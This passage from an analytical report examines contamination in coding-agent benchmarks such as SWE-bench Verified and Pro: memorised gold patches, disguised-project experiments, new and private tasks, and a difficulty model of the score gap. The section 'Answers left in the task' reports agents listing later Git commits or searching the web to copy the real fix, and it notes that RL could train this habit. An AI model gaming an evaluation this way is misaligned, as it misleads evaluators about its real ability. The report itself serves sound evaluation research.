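This gives 76.3% for TRAE and 67.3% for OpenHands. After the correction, TRAE is 1.6 points below its expected score and OpenHands is 5.3 points below. A score on 174 tasks has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the TRAE gap could easily be due to chance.

The true effect could still be larger, because models may have seen solutions to some of the tasks counted as clean. A fix that developers later rewrote disappears from recent copies of the project but stays in the original pull request. Mid-training for coding agents uses pull requests, and Wu and colleagues' method doesn't check for them.

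Models can still fail tasks whose fixes they have seen. All ten systems failed 30 of the tasks that Wu and colleagues counted as contaminated, in 16 cases because they looked in the wrong part of the code. The effect of contamination also seems to be shrinking. The best entry for each model lost 42.5% of its score on clean tasks in 2023 and about 5% in 2025.

Chen, Yang and colleagues instead disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent worked in the disguised project, and a program translated its changes back for grading.

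| Model | Original Verified tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

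Renaming makes a remembered patch harder to use, but it also removes ordinary familiarity with the project. It can also replace a helpful name with a confusing one, which would slow down even an agent that had never seen the code. In the two models whose behaviour the team analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore probably overstates how much recall of gold patches adds to scores.

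To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, the team tried it on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.3% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This suggests the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on Verified, it would have resolved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could have hidden a drop that small.

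Developers also screen their own results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of other coding work, Anthropic excludes SWE-bench problems that its models seem to have memorised from its headline scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that the model kept a large lead however strict the filter was. Memorised patches that the filter can detect are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lead.

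No such filter is fully reliable. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running a model in separate sessions, on the theory that remembered solutions will be the same each time and reasoned ones will vary. But many SWE-bench fixes are only a line or two long, so a competent model may write the same fix every time without having memorised it. A model can also remember the idea behind a fix and express it in new code.

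### Answers left in the task

An agent can look up a fix instead of remembering it. In 2025, users of SWE-bench found that some task environments included Git commits, or recorded code changes, from later in the project's history. An agent could list all the commits, find the one that fixed the bug and copy it. The benchmark's maintainers had seen this in a small share of runs, mostly by newer models, and released new environments without the later commits.

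Epoch AI now deletes all repository history after the date of the issue and blocks network access in its own runs. Both steps matter because the merged fix is usually on the public web too. Cursor has found agents copying fixes from both the history and the web on newer benchmarks. It also describes an environment that contained a build of the program made after the bug was fixed, which gave the agent a clue that a fix existed.

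This kind of leak could make post-training seem to improve coding ability more than it does. If the training environments contain later commits, a model can learn during RL to search for them. Its resolve rate would then rise on a benchmark with the same leak, even if it were no better at repairing bugs.

The issue can also contain the answer, as Augustin's ticket does. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose issue text or comments gave the solution. Such a task tests whether a model can carry out a proposed fix more than whether it can find one. Using the suggestion isn't cheating, since developers normally follow suggestions in bug reports.

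### Removing the benchmark from training data

Kimi-Dev, daVinci-Dev and Meta's CWM excluded SWE-bench's projects from their software training data. This makes it much less likely that their models learned the gold patches from the mid-training data.

Filtering benchmark projects out of the training data does not remove what a model already remembers from earlier training. Kimi-Dev and the daVinci-Dev models started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained on a large amount of public code, very probably including Django. Meta did all of CWM's training itself, so it could control what went into every stage. Even with that control, filtering by project name misses forks, copies of the code inside other projects, release notes and blog posts about a bug.

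An ablation partly controls for memorisation, because the versions with and without mid-training start from the same model and inherit the same memorised solutions. If both reproduce the same 20 patches, those tasks don't affect the difference between their scores. But mid-training could also make memorised solutions easier to retrieve. A model trained to turn issues into edits may be better at reproducing a Django fix it saw in pretraining, even if its mid-training data contain nothing from Django. Some of the gain would then be elicitation of memorised solutions rather than of coding skill.

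### New tasks and private tasks

If a task was written after a model's training, the model can't have memorised the gold patch or seen later versions of the project, though it may still know an older version well. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) continually and automatically collects new tasks from GitHub, and runs every model in the same simple harness. SWE-bench-Live also adds new issues over time.

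New tasks help test whether a training stage's gains come from recall, because such gains should appear only on old tasks. Golubev and colleagues' RL gains held up on newer tasks they had kept out of training. In the NVIDIA experiments, mid-training helped the larger model more on DeepSWE's newly written tasks than on Verified. The difference may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that the model benefited from remembering Verified patches.

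Comparing a model's scores on old and new tasks is less informative. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of Verified and 17.3% of the March 2026 SWE-rebench tasks, a gap of about 30 points. When the familiar names in Verified were disguised, it still scored 35.6%, about 18 points higher than on the new tasks. The new tasks were probably harder. Their difficulty can also change from month to month, and with 110 tasks, the 17.3% score has a standard error of 3.6 points.

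The SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026 are a fair test for GPT-5.4-mini, but the training data of a model built a year later may include all of their fixes. To compare models of different ages on unseen tasks, an evaluator has to use issues newer than the newest model.

Tasks from private code stay useful longer as tests and remove most of the advantage of knowing a public project. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that on CursorBench, which uses such tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% and GPT-5.5 64.3%. Strong models can therefore do a lot of work on code they are unlikely to have memorised, but these scores don't show how much memory adds on SWE-bench Verified, because CursorBench tasks are larger and less clearly described.

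### Why the Verified–Pro gap doesn't measure leakage

Models score lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified. Memory may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But Pro's tasks also require much larger changes, so the difference doesn't measure how much memory adds to the Verified score.

A simple calculation shows how large a gap difficulty alone could produce. Suppose that a Pro task is like three Verified tasks in a row, all of which the model must get right, and that it remembers nothing about either benchmark. Its Pro score would then be the cube of its Verified score:

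$$s_{\text{Pro}} = s_{\text{Verified}}^3$$

The table compares this with the scores of three Anthropic models. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of notes on the system card, and the figures for Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap in points | Pro score if only difficulty mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
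| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 | 52.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 85.7% |

The number three is an assumption that fits Opus 4.6 better than the other two models. The calculation shows that a 27-point gap could arise without any leakage, but it doesn't rule out that these models memorised some solutions.

The gap between Verified and Pro scores also shrank by about 11 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If the gap measured leakage, Mythos Preview would have to depend much less on memorised solutions than Opus 4.6. A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview is better at long tasks and Verified scores had little room left to improve. Pro's flawed tests and missing instructions also widen the gap.

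To separate leakage from difficulty, an evaluator needs to compare old and new tasks of the same size from the same projects, or compare the original tasks with versions altered to make them harder to recognise.
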